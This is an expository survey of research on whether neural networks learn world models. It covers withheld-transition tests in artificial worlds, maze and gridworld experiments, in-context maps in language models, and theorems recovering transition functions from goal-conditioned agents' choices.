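Each world has 1,024 states and a few actions. The states are arbitrary labels, so state 2 is near state 1 only if an action connects them. To build a world in which "right" undoes "left", the researchers randomly chose where "left" leads from each state, using every state as a destination exactly once, and defined "right" as the reverse. In other worlds, two actions commute (forward then right leads to the same state as right then forward), action C does the same as A followed by B, or an action is periodic (repeating it three, four or five times leads back to the start).

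The training data contained 95% of the transitions, with the other 5% withheld. Suppose the data include (2, left, 1), meaning that left leads from state 2 to state 1, but not (1, right, 2). Right undoes left, so right must lead from 1 to 2. The network isn't told that right undoes left, but it could learn this from the data, which include both directions for about 920 of the 1,024 connections.

With this ordinary method, called next-state training, transformers got 100% of the seen transitions right and 0.4% of the withheld ones, which is less than one correct answer per run on average. A random guess would be right 0.1% of the time. Widening the network from 0.33 million to 5.6 million weights didn't help, nor did enlarging the world to 8,192 states or training for up to 300,000 steps. Recurrent and state-space networks failed too. Next-state training taught only the trivial rule that two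 actions always do the same thing.

"Right" never leads from two different states to the same state, and about 50 states would be missing from its recorded outcomes. Even a network that had learned only this could have beaten these scores, because guessing among the missing states would have been correct about 2% of the time.

When the networks got a withheld pair such as (1, right) wrong, they often predicted the state that *left* leads to from 1. Such copy errors made up 64% of next-state mistakes across all the worlds and architectures, and 58% for transformers. In the nine-cell grid, the same error for (5, N) would be to predict 8, 4 or 5, the outcomes of S, W and E. Copying makes sense only if the actions have identical effects, which the training data contradict at almost every state. Perhaps the networks had learned which states tend to follow state 1, and predicted one of those when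 the exact pair was new.

### A correct table and no rule

These next-state networks seem to have memorised their transitions. They correctly predicted the transitions they were trained on, but behaved as if they had no rule for predicting the others. If training had covered all the state-action pairs, the same method would presumably have produced the complete transition function.

The networks also had little need to compress the transitions. Each outcome is one of 1,024 states, which takes 10 bits to record, so the full transition table for the left-right world takes about 20,000 bits, and even the smallest network had 330,000 weights.

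Withheld transitions cause more errors on longer sequences, which are more likely to include one. In a separate test, *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs* withheld 16 of 124 state-action pairs from training, then gave transformers sequences of eight actions. The transformers always predicted the final state correctly if the sequence avoided the withheld pairs. If it didn't, they were wrong about 98% of the time, slightly worse than guessing among the 31 states. Although only 13% of the pairs were withheld, two-thirds of the sequences used at least one of them. According to the paper, this pattern is consistent with memorisation but doesn't identify what the networks do internally.

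That caution matters because a network can memorise facts without storing them as a table. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained transformers on the individual connections of a fixed graph and some routes through it. The networks' vectors reflected how many steps apart two nodes were, even for nodes that had never appeared together, and the networks found routes to endpoints whose routes were not in the training data. On large graphs, though, the training data had to list every connection in both directions, so a network can store connections in a much richer form than a table and still need training data showing that a path from 2 to 1 also runs from 1 to 2.

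### Hiding the intermediate states

Detkov and Thomson then trained the same networks on the same paths but hid the intermediate states from the input. For the path 7, left, 4, right, 7, the network still has to predict the 4, but it reads only "7 left right" instead of "7 left 4 right" before predicting the final 7. No path in either format contains a withheld transition.

With two actions per path, accuracy on withheld transitions rose to an average of 96% for the inverse, commuting and composition rules, across all the architectures. The improvement came late in training. In the left-right world, transformers had learned all the seen transitions after 1,200 steps but needed 16,000 to get half of the withheld ones right, so stopping once the seen transitions were learned would have made the method appear not to work.

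A likely explanation is that next-state training lets the network look up each answer from the last state and action. When the intermediate state is hidden, the network has to represent the result of the first action in a form it can use to apply the second. This favours learning one operation for "right" that works on any state, and if that operation cancels "left" at 900 states, it may well do so at the others. The experiments don't confirm this, because they measured predictions and not activations. Limited capacity can't be the reason, because a table of all the two-action paths would have had only about 4,000 rows. In the coloured rooms, training a network to predict three colours ahead without seeing those in between improved its map in a similar way.

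*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (Gray, 2026) reports a related effect in cellular automata, which are rows of 0s and 1s where each cell's next value depends on the cells around it. In the strictest test, a cell becomes 1 if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are 1, and Gray withheld the outcome of one of the eight possible three-cell patterns from training. A model can't predict the withheld outcome by copying the outcomes of the most similar patterns. For example, 111 gives 1, but the patterns that differ from it in one place, 110, 101 and 011, all give 0.

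When Gray trained small transformers to predict four steps in a row from their own predictions, only 8 of 80 short training runs recovered the missing outcome. With a wider rule and 8 of 32 patterns withheld, all ten runs succeeded, but none did when the networks predicted only one step. Gray's networks had an advantage over Detkov and Thomson's because the withheld patterns occurred in training and a wrong guess caused visible errors one step later. Gray's training data therefore contained evidence about the missing outcomes, while paths that avoid a transition altogether can only provide evidence about the rule.

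Even with the states hidden, no network learned periodic rules. If three uses of an action always lead back to the start, then two seen transitions on a loop imply the third, but accuracy on these rules stayed below 1%. This was true even with eight actions per path, so short paths weren't the problem, and Detkov and Thomson have no explanation. The composition result also depended partly on the training data. When C was missing at a state, the training paths could still include A followed by B from that state, which leads to the same state as C. Without those paths, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%.

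The same change helped pretrained language models of up to 4 billion parameters. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned them on family facts written either as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" or as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Models trained on the first wording got almost no withheld facts about grandparents right, while those trained on the second got 73% right. Neither wording taught the models to infer a child from a parent, which is harder because a parent may have several children. In an artificial family tree, accuracy on that inference fell from 99% to 63% when one parent in ten had a second child.

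### Inferences that depend on other inferences

Some withheld transitions follow directly from seen ones, while others follow only after the learner has inferred something else. Suppose a learner knows that E and S commute in the nine-cell grid, but its data omit (4, E) and (7, E). From cell 1, E then S leads through 2 to 5, and S alone leads to 4, so E must lead from 4 to 5. Using this inferred transition, the learner can repeat the argument from cell 4, where E then S leads through 5 to 8 and S alone leads to 7, so E must lead from 7 to 8.

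Detkov and Thomson define a transition's proof depth as the number of rounds it needs, which is 1 for (4, E) and 2 for (7, E). They trained transformers on a commuting world, withholding transitions at depths from 1 to 8. With two-action paths and hidden states, accuracy on the withheld transitions was 95% at depth 1, 49% at depth 2, 15% at depth 3 and 5% at depth 4. With next-state training, accuracy was at chance at every depth.

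Small errors accumulating from round to round can't explain such a steep drop in accuracy. Each inference uses three other transitions. Even if the network had to infer all three, got each right 95% of the time, and combined them correctly 95% of the time, its accuracy at depth 2 would be about 0.95^4, or 81%.

Longer training paths raised accuracy at depth 2 to about 92% with three actions per path and 95% with four, though accuracy on the deepest transitions levelled off at around 20%. The four-action networks also learned the depths in order, reaching half their final accuracy at depth 1 after 26,000 steps and at depth 4 after 236,000. Only 3% of their correct inferences came before the transitions they depended on had been learned, compared with the 11% expected from the timing alone. The networks seem to build later inferences on earlier ones, but slowly and unreliably.

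### Rooms, mazes and informative coordinates

Arbitrary labels make the test unusually hard. If the input gives each cell's row and column, a network can learn that E usually adds one to the column and apply this to a cell where E never occurred in training. Random labels carry no information about a state's neighbours. The failure of next-state training in these worlds therefore doesn't show that it would fail on a grid with informative coordinates.

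Detkov and Thomson's experiments in simulated 3D rooms suggest that appearance helps, but not by much. An agent moved forward, backward, left or right, and the network predicted the next camera image. Opposite moves cancel and different moves commute only where nothing is in the way, which was about 80% of the time. Detkov and Thomson withheld transitions only where these rules held. The rules can also fail at walls in the nine-cell grid. From cell 2, E then S leads to 6, but S then E ends in 5 because a wall blocks the move east.

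| Training | Inverse moves | Commuting moves |
|---|---|---|
| No network, shifts the image | 41% | 44% |
| Intermediate images shown | 50% | 51% |
| Intermediate images hidden | 83% | 93% |
| Intermediate states shown, labels only | chance | chance |
| Intermediate states hidden, labels only | 94% | 98% |

The network could have achieved most of its performance on images by shifting the picture sideways. When the researchers replaced the images with labels, performance after next-state training fell back to chance.

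Results are better for mazes with explicit coordinates. Potapov (2026), in *AGI Maze Prediction Datasets*, trained small transformers to read a maze drawn in text characters and an action, then output the agent's new row and column. None of the test mazes appeared in training. On 3 × 3 mazes the transformer made no mistakes. On 4 × 5 mazes it got 83% right after 2,215 training examples and 100% after 6,758. Rivers, which carry the agent along several cells, made prediction harder. Accuracy was 98% on 3 × 3 mazes with rivers and peaked at 96% on 3 × 4 mazes with rivers.

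Testing on new layouts differs from withholding state-action pairs, however. A 3 × 3 maze has nine cells and four actions, and the outcome of a move depends mostly on whether something blocks it. The 2,211 training examples probably cover all 72 combinations of cell, action and blocked or unblocked. The network has to find the relevant wall in an unfamiliar map, which a table for a single maze couldn't do, but it never has to predict a move it hasn't already seen from the same cell. Withholding all eastward moves from one cell, in every maze, would test whether it can use the coordinates to infer them.

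Potapov also gave networks several actions at once without the positions in between. The table compares an ordinary transformer, one with extra memory cells in no particular arrangement, and one whose memory is a two-dimensional grid. The grid model starts from the map, updates the grid after each action, and must produce its answer from the grid alone.

| Maze and number of actions | Ordinary | Extra memory | Grid memory |
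|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 with keys, 4 actions | 97.9% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 4 × 4 with keys, 2 actions | 95.1% | 88.6% | 100% |
| 3 × 4 with rivers, 2 actions | 88.1% | 86.8% | 97.3% |

The extra memory helped only when its layout matched the maze. Potapov argues that the ordinary transformer hasn't fully learned the general rules, because it needs more data for larger mazes even though the rules stay the same. This is plausible, but the transformer also has to learn to read more positions in the text when the maze is larger.

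How far a network seems to generalise depends heavily on how the test differs from the training data. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) trained a model to predict the next state in planning problems from fixed numerical representations of their text. The model was nearly perfect on new transitions from problems it had already seen, only partly successful on new problems of a familiar type, and close to chance on new types of problem.

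### Familiar paths and rare branches

A stored table can accurately simulate whole trajectories as well as single steps, so accurate trajectories may not be stronger evidence that a model has learned the transition function. Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* with a program that only memorises. Given a state and an action, it finds the most similar transition among 10,000 recorded random transitions and copies the outcome. The transitions came from a toy simulation of a software project, which tracks a backlog of work, technical debt and bugs.

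When the test trajectories resembled the recorded ones, the program reproduced all eight exactly. It scored 30% on questions chosen to cover every branch of the simulation's rules. A small neural network trained on the same records scored 50%, and 0% when the quantities were ten times larger. These scores are evidence about the test, but they don't show what transformers learn, because neither predictor was a transformer.

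The data may partly explain the low scores. One rule in the simulation adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs. This adds nothing when the debt is below four, so a random agent that seldom builds up debt produces few transitions that show the rule. In a later experiment, Schwoebel and colleagues hid one of 108 possible versions of the rules and eliminated those that didn't fit the observed transitions. Random actions didn't identify the hidden version within the allotted steps in two of five cases, while actions chosen to distinguish between the remaining candidates identified it after 11 transitions on average. Detkov and Thomson avoid this problem by checking that the data determine every withheld answer.

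### The number of actions to learn

Accuracy on a transition can also depend on what else the network has to learn. In *Internalized Experience*, Long, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters on artificial worlds of objects and their properties. Given a state and an action identified only by an arbitrary name, the model had to write out the complete next state. The test was always the same 200 questions about five actions. The model got 98.7% right when the training data covered only those five actions, but 47.7% when the data also covered 15 others, although the rules for the original five hadn't changed.

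Long and colleagues conclude that rules become harder to learn alongside other rules. But they kept the total amount of training fixed, so with 20 actions each one would have received about a quarter as many examples. That alone might account for much of the fall in accuracy, and a comparison with equal training per action would settle the question. Variety also mattered, since with 20 actions and the same number of training steps, increasing the number of different state-action pairs from 50 to 1,600 raised accuracy from 21% to 46%. On the related task of recognising which actions are possible, the performance of models with 3 to 8 billion parameters still declined as the number of actions grew, but by less.

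Training on one rule can hinder or help a network in learning another. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) trained transformers on two rules for continuing number sequences and tested them on withheld examples of each. A network trained only on 30% of the second rule's examples learned to predict the rest, but adding 5% of the first rule's examples made it fail. A network couldn't learn the first rule from 30% of its examples alone, but could when half of the second rule's examples were added. A network's score on withheld transitions for one action may therefore depend as much on the mix of training data as on the rule itself.

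## Gridworld models that choose actions from transitions in context

The networks tested on withheld transitions had to store a world's transitions in their weights. A network can also choose actions in a world it has never seen if its input contains a record of exploration in that world. How much the network needs to learn from that record depends on the task, because simple rules that map observations directly to actions are often enough.

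### Two small decision transformers

Joseph Bloom analyzed the internals of two networks of this simpler kind in 2023. Both learned to imitate recorded agents in MiniGrid, a collection of small gridworld tasks, and took a desired return as input.

The first, described in *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (Bloom, 2023), has one layer. Its agent must reach a goal without hitting walls or moving obstacles, and the network receives only the desired return and the agent's current view. Bloom found that the network mostly picked actions by combining the return with a feature of the view, such as an obstacle straight ahead. The agent walked into obstacles even when the desired return was high if one attention head was switched off, and entered the goal when the desired return was −1 if the other was. Wall avoidance came largely from a weighted sum of two numbers describing the square ahead.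 This sum favoured going forward by 1.42 when the square held the goal and opposed it by 3.17 when it held a wall.

Bloom calls this a proof of concept rather than rigorous evidence. Still, none of these rules requires predicting where the agent or the obstacles will be next. The recorded agent had learned to avoid walls, and the network only had to copy its choices.

The second network, MemoryDT, has three layers. At the start of its task the agent sees a key or a ball, and at the end of a corridor it has to turn towards the matching object. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (Bloom, 2023) reports that the network follows a fixed routine with one real decision. In one of the four layouts, it turns round to look at the first object again before choosing. This resembles planning to gather information, though the network could have copied the habit from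 its training data.

Bloom and Bailey (2023), in *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, found a direction in MemoryDT's input vectors that separates keys from balls. Adding two decoy objects of the wrong kind to the first view usually shifted the model's left-right preference 80% to 90% as much as swapping the real object did. Editing the direction had a similar effect, though in one layout with a high desired return the preference didn't flip. MemoryDT therefore stores a fact about the state and uses it to choose actions, which doesn't require predicting where those actions lead.

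### New labels for the same grid

The task is harder when the network must also infer what its inputs represent. Fang and Rajan (2025), in *From Memories to Maps*, trained a three-layer transformer on many 5 × 5 gridworlds without internal walls. Each world labels its cells with new random vectors of ten numbers, and the reward's location varies between worlds. The five actions (up, right, down, left and stay) have the same effects in every world.

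In training, the input contains up to 200 transitions from a mostly random walk. Each transition is a single "memory token" that holds a cell's label, the action, the next cell's label and the reward. A final token, the query, holds only the label of the agent's current cell, and the network learns to output the best action from there. The targets come from an optimal policy instead of the recorded walk, unlike in ordinary next-token training, and the network never has to output a next state.

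In new worlds, the model got close to the maximum return once its input contained a single reward. Q-learning trained from scratch on the same transitions did much worse, as expected, since it had no earlier experience of such grids.

### From transitions to an angle

Suppose the input contains (A, right, B) and (B, down, C), where the letters label cells. A network that has learned what the actions do can place C one column to the right of A and one row below it. If the input also contains (B, right, B), where the agent tries to move right but stays in place, the network can infer that B is at the right-hand edge. Fang and Rajan suggest that their network combines neighbouring transitions in roughly this way. Their evidence is that memory tokens attend mostly to nearby cells in the first layer and more widely in the second.

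To look for the resulting map, they entered each cell's label as the query and plotted the activations along the two directions in which they varied most. The plot showed no spatial order with one transition in the input, but showed a recognisable grid with 250, whether or not the input included rewards. Activations for the same cell also became similar across worlds with different labels. By the second layer, linear probes tested on new worlds predicted the agent's row and column with a combined error of less than one cell, and accurately predicted the direction of the goal.

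The researchers then blocked the query's attention to selected memory tokens, one layer at a time. In the second layer, blocking tokens near the agent or the goal made the network's choices worse. Blocking tokens for the cells in between made no difference in any layer. The network therefore seems to compute the angle from the agent to the goal and move in that direction. This works on an open grid, but the angle would be misleading if a wall were in the way.

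After seeing only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took the shortest path in over 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random moves. These shortcuts often crossed cells that were missing from its input. The labels helped because Fang and Rajan gave nearby cells similar vectors, so even an unseen cell's label gave some information about its position. They tested independent labels mostly in a second family of tasks, where the results were similar.

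### Mazes shaped like trees

The mazes in the second family branch in two at each level, with seven levels and up to 127 cells. The agent can move to the left child, the right child or the parent, or stay in place, and the reward is at the end of a branch. The training mazes had random gaps, while the test maze was always the complete tree, with new labels. A network trained on the incomplete mazes learned to find the reward in the complete one after only a few rewards had appeared in its input.

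In the complete tree, going up is best everywhere except in the six cells on the route from the root down to the reward. The network goes up by default. For the six exceptions, it seems to mark the memory tokens on the route. Probes could first identify these tokens near the reward and the root, and in later layers they could also identify the ones in between. When Fang and Rajan let the query in the last layer attend only to tokens that involved its own cell, the network's choices didn't get worse. They didn't get worse when attention was further restricted to tokens on the route either, but they did when it was restricted to tokens off the route.

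They also argue that the network can infer inverse actions, partly because it beat Q-learning from cells that first appeared after the last reward. Going up by default would explain this result equally well. The walk starts at the root and passes through all six cells on the route before reaching the reward, so any cell that first appears later is off the route, where going up is correct.

Probes provide better evidence. Given an upward move, they could decode which downward move would undo it. But the walk must have entered each cell from above before leaving it upwards, so that downward move was already in the input, and the probes didn't test the model on held-out transitions.

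### Model-free, model-based or neither

Fang and Rajan conclude that their networks use neither model-free nor model-based methods, the two broad families of reinforcement learning. Model-free methods, such as Q-learning, learn from rewards how good each action is without predicting the next state. Model-based methods use a transition function to work out where actions lead before choosing one.

They report, as evidence against model-free learning, that the activations fit a value based on straight-line distance to the goal better than one based on the number of moves. Since the agent can't move diagonally, this suggests that the probe is decoding the map. In the tree mazes, values were reliable only within two or three steps of the reward, which isn't far enough to guide the agent across the maze. These probes give little reason to think that the networks use values, though they don't rule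 it out.

Such values do appear in Llama 3 70B. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied the model as it solved simple reinforcement learning tasks in its prompt. They found features that closely match temporal-difference errors, the gaps between current value estimates and the targets that Q-learning moves them towards. Intervening on these features confirmed that they help compute Q-values.

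Fang and Rajan's case against model-based planning rests on a narrow definition, which requires a planner to retrieve the intermediate states when it chooses an action. The tree network doesn't do this, but by their account it joins recorded transitions into a route before the query arrives and stores the result. A conventional planner could also search backwards from the goal once and store the answer. Blocking the query's attention can't rule out such advance planning, because the memory tokens have already joined the transitions. Their claim is better supported for the open grid, where an angle makes a search unnecessary.

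What the networks learned in training differs from what they read in each new world:

| | 5 × 5 grids | Tree mazes |
|---|---|---|
| In the weights | how actions change position, and the size of the grid | what the actions mean, and that going up is usually best |
| In the input | which label belongs to which cell, and where the reward is | the same, plus which branches exist |

In these gridworlds, the transition function between positions never changes, so anything the network has learned about it is stored in the weights. The transition function between *labels* is new in each world, and the input contains examples of it. A stricter test would also change what the actions do, so that "right" might move the agent down in the next world. The network would then have to learn their effects from its input.

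### Language models with a map they barely use

Fang and Rajan's training rewarded the network for acting on its map. A language model can form a map of a new grid but be able to do little with it. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, arranged unrelated words such as "apple", "sand" and "math" in a grid and prompted a model with a random walk through the grid. As the walk got longer, the model increasingly predicted valid next words, and its activations came to mirror the grid.

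*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) adds a task after the walk. The prompt gives example pairs that follow an unstated rule, such as "two cells down", and the model has to apply the rule to a new word. The model has to infer the grid from the walk, whereas in a maze task the prompt can list the connections.

Four open models formed the map but got only about 40% of answers right on 4 × 4 grids, with both one-step and two-step rules. With a one-step rule, guessing any neighbour seen in the walk would score 33.3%. With a two-step rule, guessing could also be right a third of the time, because the six examples use 12 of the 16 words and the question uses another, which leaves only three to choose from.

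Some models scored above 75% when the prompt gave every word's coordinates, so the models weren't simply bad at learning rules from examples. The map was less clear in the activations for the example pairs than in those for the walk. Even next-word prediction became unreliable when the walk was in the user's message and the model had to answer in its reply, although the map was just as good.

Lepori and colleagues also tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, leading 2025 models that reason in writing before answering. These did better when the words formed a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. The Gemini models were almost perfect when given the coordinates. Hints about the grid's size helped, but no model reached perfect accuracy with them.

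This may be because the map plays little part in predicting the walk. The walk lists only states, so predicting the next word requires only the policy-averaged transition, which a model can estimate by recalling what followed each word earlier. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B. In an induction circuit, one attention head copies information about the previous token, and a second head uses it to find what followed the current word earlier. Switching off the 32 strongest heads of the second type cut the probability given to valid next words from about 0.90 to 0.40. Switching off the 32 strongest of the first type cut it to 0.30, while switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to 0.85.

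Arditi also showed how the map could be a by-product of copying information about the previous word. In a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbour, so this copying makes neighbouring words' activations more alike. Arditi added to each of 16 random vectors the average of its neighbours' vectors, and a plot of the results showed the grid. This toy model doesn't explain why the map in a real network becomes clear only late in the walk.

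Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that recall is only part of the explanation. They copied late activations from a prompt with a grid into one with a ring, which made the model favour grid connections that the ring prompt never showed. This is weak evidence that the model inferred a map, because the copied activations came from a prompt that showed the grid, and they may already have contained the prediction. In a more informative steering test, adding the average difference between grid and ring activations moved predictions about 45% of the way towards the grid, while random directions had almost no effect. Connections missing from the prompt were much harder to steer.

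Language models can make more use of the map when the prompt includes solved problems. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put up to 32 solved problems before the question, each with its own walk and its own arrangement of words. Accuracy on the two-step task rose in nine models from seven families, and solved problems based on a graph of a different shape also helped. Removing the map from the activations of three Qwen3 models reduced accuracy more than removing random directions did, and this difference was larger with solved problems in the prompt. Probes could read the map equally well with or without the solved problems, though from different directions in the activations. Some of the gain in accuracy might still come from learning to rule out words already used in the example pairs, which requires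 no map.

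## Computing the transition function from an agent's choices

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from routes generated by a network trained on taxi rides. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent's choices between goals can be enough to recover the transition function. If the agent does well at enough multi-step goals, its policy determines every transition probability to within a known error, and a short algorithm can compute these probabilities without access to the agent's activations. Planning derives a policy from a transition function and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning derives the goal from a policy and a transition function. This algorithm derives the transition function from the policy and the goals.

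The theorem assumes an agent that is competent at achieving goals, whereas most of the networks in the earlier experiments learned to predict tokens. How far the theorem applies to those networks depends on what it requires of the agent.

### Goals, depth and failure rate

The agent is goal-conditioned, so its policy takes a goal as input along with the history. The simplest goals are to reach certain states or take certain actions now, at the next step, or eventually. Longer goals combine these in sequence, such as "reach cell 3, then cell 7", or as alternatives joined by "or". The goal depth n is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence, so "reach cell 3, then cell 7" has depth 2.

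For every goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ must succeed with probability at least (1 − δ) times the best possible policy's probability of success. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.25 has to achieve it at least 60% of the time.

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent observes the full state and has a deterministic policy, but they assume nothing about its training or architecture. The environment must have finitely many states and a fixed transition function, and the agent must be able to get from any state to any other. The nine-cell grid meets these conditions, but a single game of Connect Four or Othello fails the last one because no move takes a disc off the board.

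### Finding where the agent switches

Suppose the floor of the grid is slippery, so that N leads from cell 5 to cell 2 with probability 0.8, and an experimenter wants to find this number. An attempt consists of going to cell 5 and choosing N. The experimenter gives the agent a goal with two options:

- take N as the very first action, then get from 5 to 2 in at most k of ten attempts
- take E as the very first action, then get from 5 to 2 in more than k of ten attempts

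The first action only commits the agent to an option. After each attempt the agent has to return to cell 5, but it has unlimited time, and some policy is certain to get it there eventually. The best possible chance of success therefore depends only on the probability that the experimenter wants to know. The binomial distribution gives these chances:

| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Best first action |
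|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.12 | 0.88 | E |
| 7 | 0.32 | 0.68 | E |
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.38 | N |
| 9 | 0.89 | 0.11 | N |

An optimal agent switches from E to N at k = 8, which gives an estimate of 8/10. If N worked only half the time, the agent would switch at k = 5. The algorithm uses only the agent's first action, so the agent doesn't need to carry out any of these goals. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state gives the whole transition function.

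A less competent agent may switch too early or too late. If δ is 0.6, the agent can pick an option with as little as 40% of the better option's chance. It could switch at 7, 8 or 9, but not at 6, where the worse option has a chance of 0.12 and the better one 0.88. The estimate would lie between 0.7 and 0.9.

### How accurate the estimate is

Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, with one subgoal for the first action and two for each attempt. In general, the estimate P̂ satisfies

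|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5, goal depth n = 51 and failure rate δ = 0, the error is at most √(0.5/50) = 0.1. This bound is loose for an optimal agent, which would switch at 12 or 13 out of 25 attempts, giving an error of 0.02. With δ = 0.9 the bound rises to 0.32, but increasing n to 501 lowers it to 0.1 again. For any δ below 1, deep enough goals make the estimate arbitrarily accurate.

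Long goals have this effect because they magnify small mistakes. Suppose an agent acts as if N worked with probability 0.8 when the true probability is 0.7. With ten attempts, its worst choice comes at k = 7, where it picks an option with a 38% chance over one with a 62% chance, giving a failure rate of 0.38. With 100 attempts, it would choose the option that requires more than 79 successes, which has less than a 2% chance, giving a failure rate of 0.98 on that goal. An agent with a low failure rate on such long goals can't be this wrong about N.

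Rare outcomes are an exception. If P = 0.01, the bound for n = 51 and δ = 0 is 0.02, twice the probability, so even a very capable agent may estimate the probabilities of unlikely transitions poorly.

For transitions that always or never happen, the bound is zero, so a single attempt is enough on the ordinary grid without slipping. Given the options that N leads from 5 to 2 or that it leads somewhere else, any agent with a failure rate below 1 has to pick the first, because the second is impossible. With 324 such goals, one for each cell, action and possible next cell, an experimenter could fill in all 36 rows of the table. The agent's choices would be the same whether it had a stored table of its own or a general rule.

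### Agents with only immediate goals

A second theorem covers myopic agents, whose goals all concern the next state. For example, a myopic agent in cell 5 might aim to be in cell 2 at the next step, or in either cell 4 or cell 8. Richens and colleagues proved that even if such an agent is optimal for every goal about the next state, its choices can't be used to narrow the range of possible values for any single transition probability.

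To prove this, suppose all four actions had identical effects. Every choice would then be optimal, so the agent's actual choices would be consistent with N leading from 5 to 2 with probability 0, 0.5 or 1.

A myopic agent's policy gives some information about the transition probabilities, so the paper's conclusion that nobody can even partly determine them from it is slightly too strong. If the agent picks N to get from 5 to 2, then no other action is more likely to lead there, which rules out an environment where N never leads from 5 to 2 and E always does. But a myopic agent's choices only show how actions compare with each other, while with the goals that involve ten attempts, we can compare an action's probability of success with a number. Even a goal with one attempt, at depth 3, shows whether P is above or below a half.

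Richens and colleagues point out that in the good regulator theorem of 1970, the policy itself counts as the model, even if it takes the same action in every state. The theorem is nevertheless often read as a proof that controlling a system requires a model of it.

### An experiment with agents that plan

To test the recovery method, Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes per state. They trained ten agents on each amount of experience, which ranged from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions.

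The researchers used a simpler algorithm that compares a run of successes with a run of failures. On the slippery grid, an optimal agent would bet on seven successes in a row (probability 0.21) over one failure (0.20), but would bet on one failure over eight successes in a row (0.17). Those two choices place P, the probability of success, between 0.797 and 0.812.

The table shows the mean error in the recovered probabilities.

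| Steps of experience | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 100 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.156 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.074 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

At every depth and amount of experience, the agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The algorithm still worked when their average failure rate was low, which suggests that the theorem's assumption is stricter than it needs to be.

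According to the appendix, these agents are model-based. Each one estimates the transition function from its experience and computes its policy from that estimate. When an agent must choose between a run of successes and a run of failures, it calculates which is more probable under its model, and the algorithm uses the choice to infer the model's transition probabilities. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can recover a model the researchers had built into the agent. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without a model would acquire one, and it involves no transformers.

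Much of the remaining error probably comes from the agents' limited experience. In 10,000 steps, an agent tries each of the 100 state-action pairs about 100 times. Estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, close to the figure in the table, so longer goals could hardly have improved the result.

### Random choices and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The first is that the policy is deterministic. The theorem still applies to an agent that chooses its first action at random, but only if its failure rate is below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin between the two options, then pursues the chosen one as well as possible, succeeds half the time whatever k is. Since the best policy succeeds with probability at most 1, this agent's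 failure rate never exceeds 0.5, even though its choices carry no information about the transition function.

Below 0.5, the experimenter can look for the value of k at which the agent's more frequent choice changes. This gives a weaker guarantee than for a deterministic agent. With P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0, the error is at most 0.18, compared with at most 0.1 for a deterministic agent.

Cifuentes also simplified the goals. With 25 attempts, the original two options together cover 2^25 (about 34 million) possible orders of successes and failures. For deterministic agents with δ below 0.5, Cifuentes proved that comparisons between one run of successes and one run of failures are enough. The error then shrinks in proportion to log n / n, faster than the 1/√n of the original bound.

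The other assumption is that the agent observes the full state. Extending the theorem to agents that don't gives a stranger result. If all nine cells look the same to the agent, it can wander at random and will eventually choose N in cell 5 as many times as the goal requires. Wandering is therefore as good as any other way of making the attempts, and only the first action requires knowledge. To choose that action correctly, the agent needs the probability that N leads from 5 to 2, even though it can never tell when it is in cell 5. The theorem doesn't cover how an agent could learn this probability.

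Cifuentes gives two exceptions. If goals refer to observations instead of true states, the agent in this featureless grid can be optimal without any information about transitions. If slower success counts for less, wandering may no longer be optimal and the proof no longer holds. These exceptions matter because many practical goals have deadlines and concern things the agent can observe.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) studied goals about observations and reached a more limited conclusion. Each goal is in effect a bet on what the agent will observe after a given series of actions. To bet well, an agent must distinguish any two histories that call for opposite confident bets, so it needs a memory that works somewhat like a belief state. But different hidden transition functions can produce the same observations, so no pattern of bets can distinguish them.

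Even the observation probabilities can be recovered only if the agent is offered the right bets. Choosing whether to bet for or against an event shows only whether the event's probability is above or below a half. Nayebi therefore lets the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent always chooses correctly when offered ten lotteries with evenly spaced chances of winning, the typical error in the recovered probability is at most 0.05.

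Nayebi also uses the average failure rate over goals instead of the worst-case rate. This suits agents like those in the experiment, which fail completely at some goals. When the agent observes the full state, the average error in the transition probabilities is at most a term that shrinks like 1/√n plus a term proportional to the average failure rate. Longer goals don't reduce the second term.

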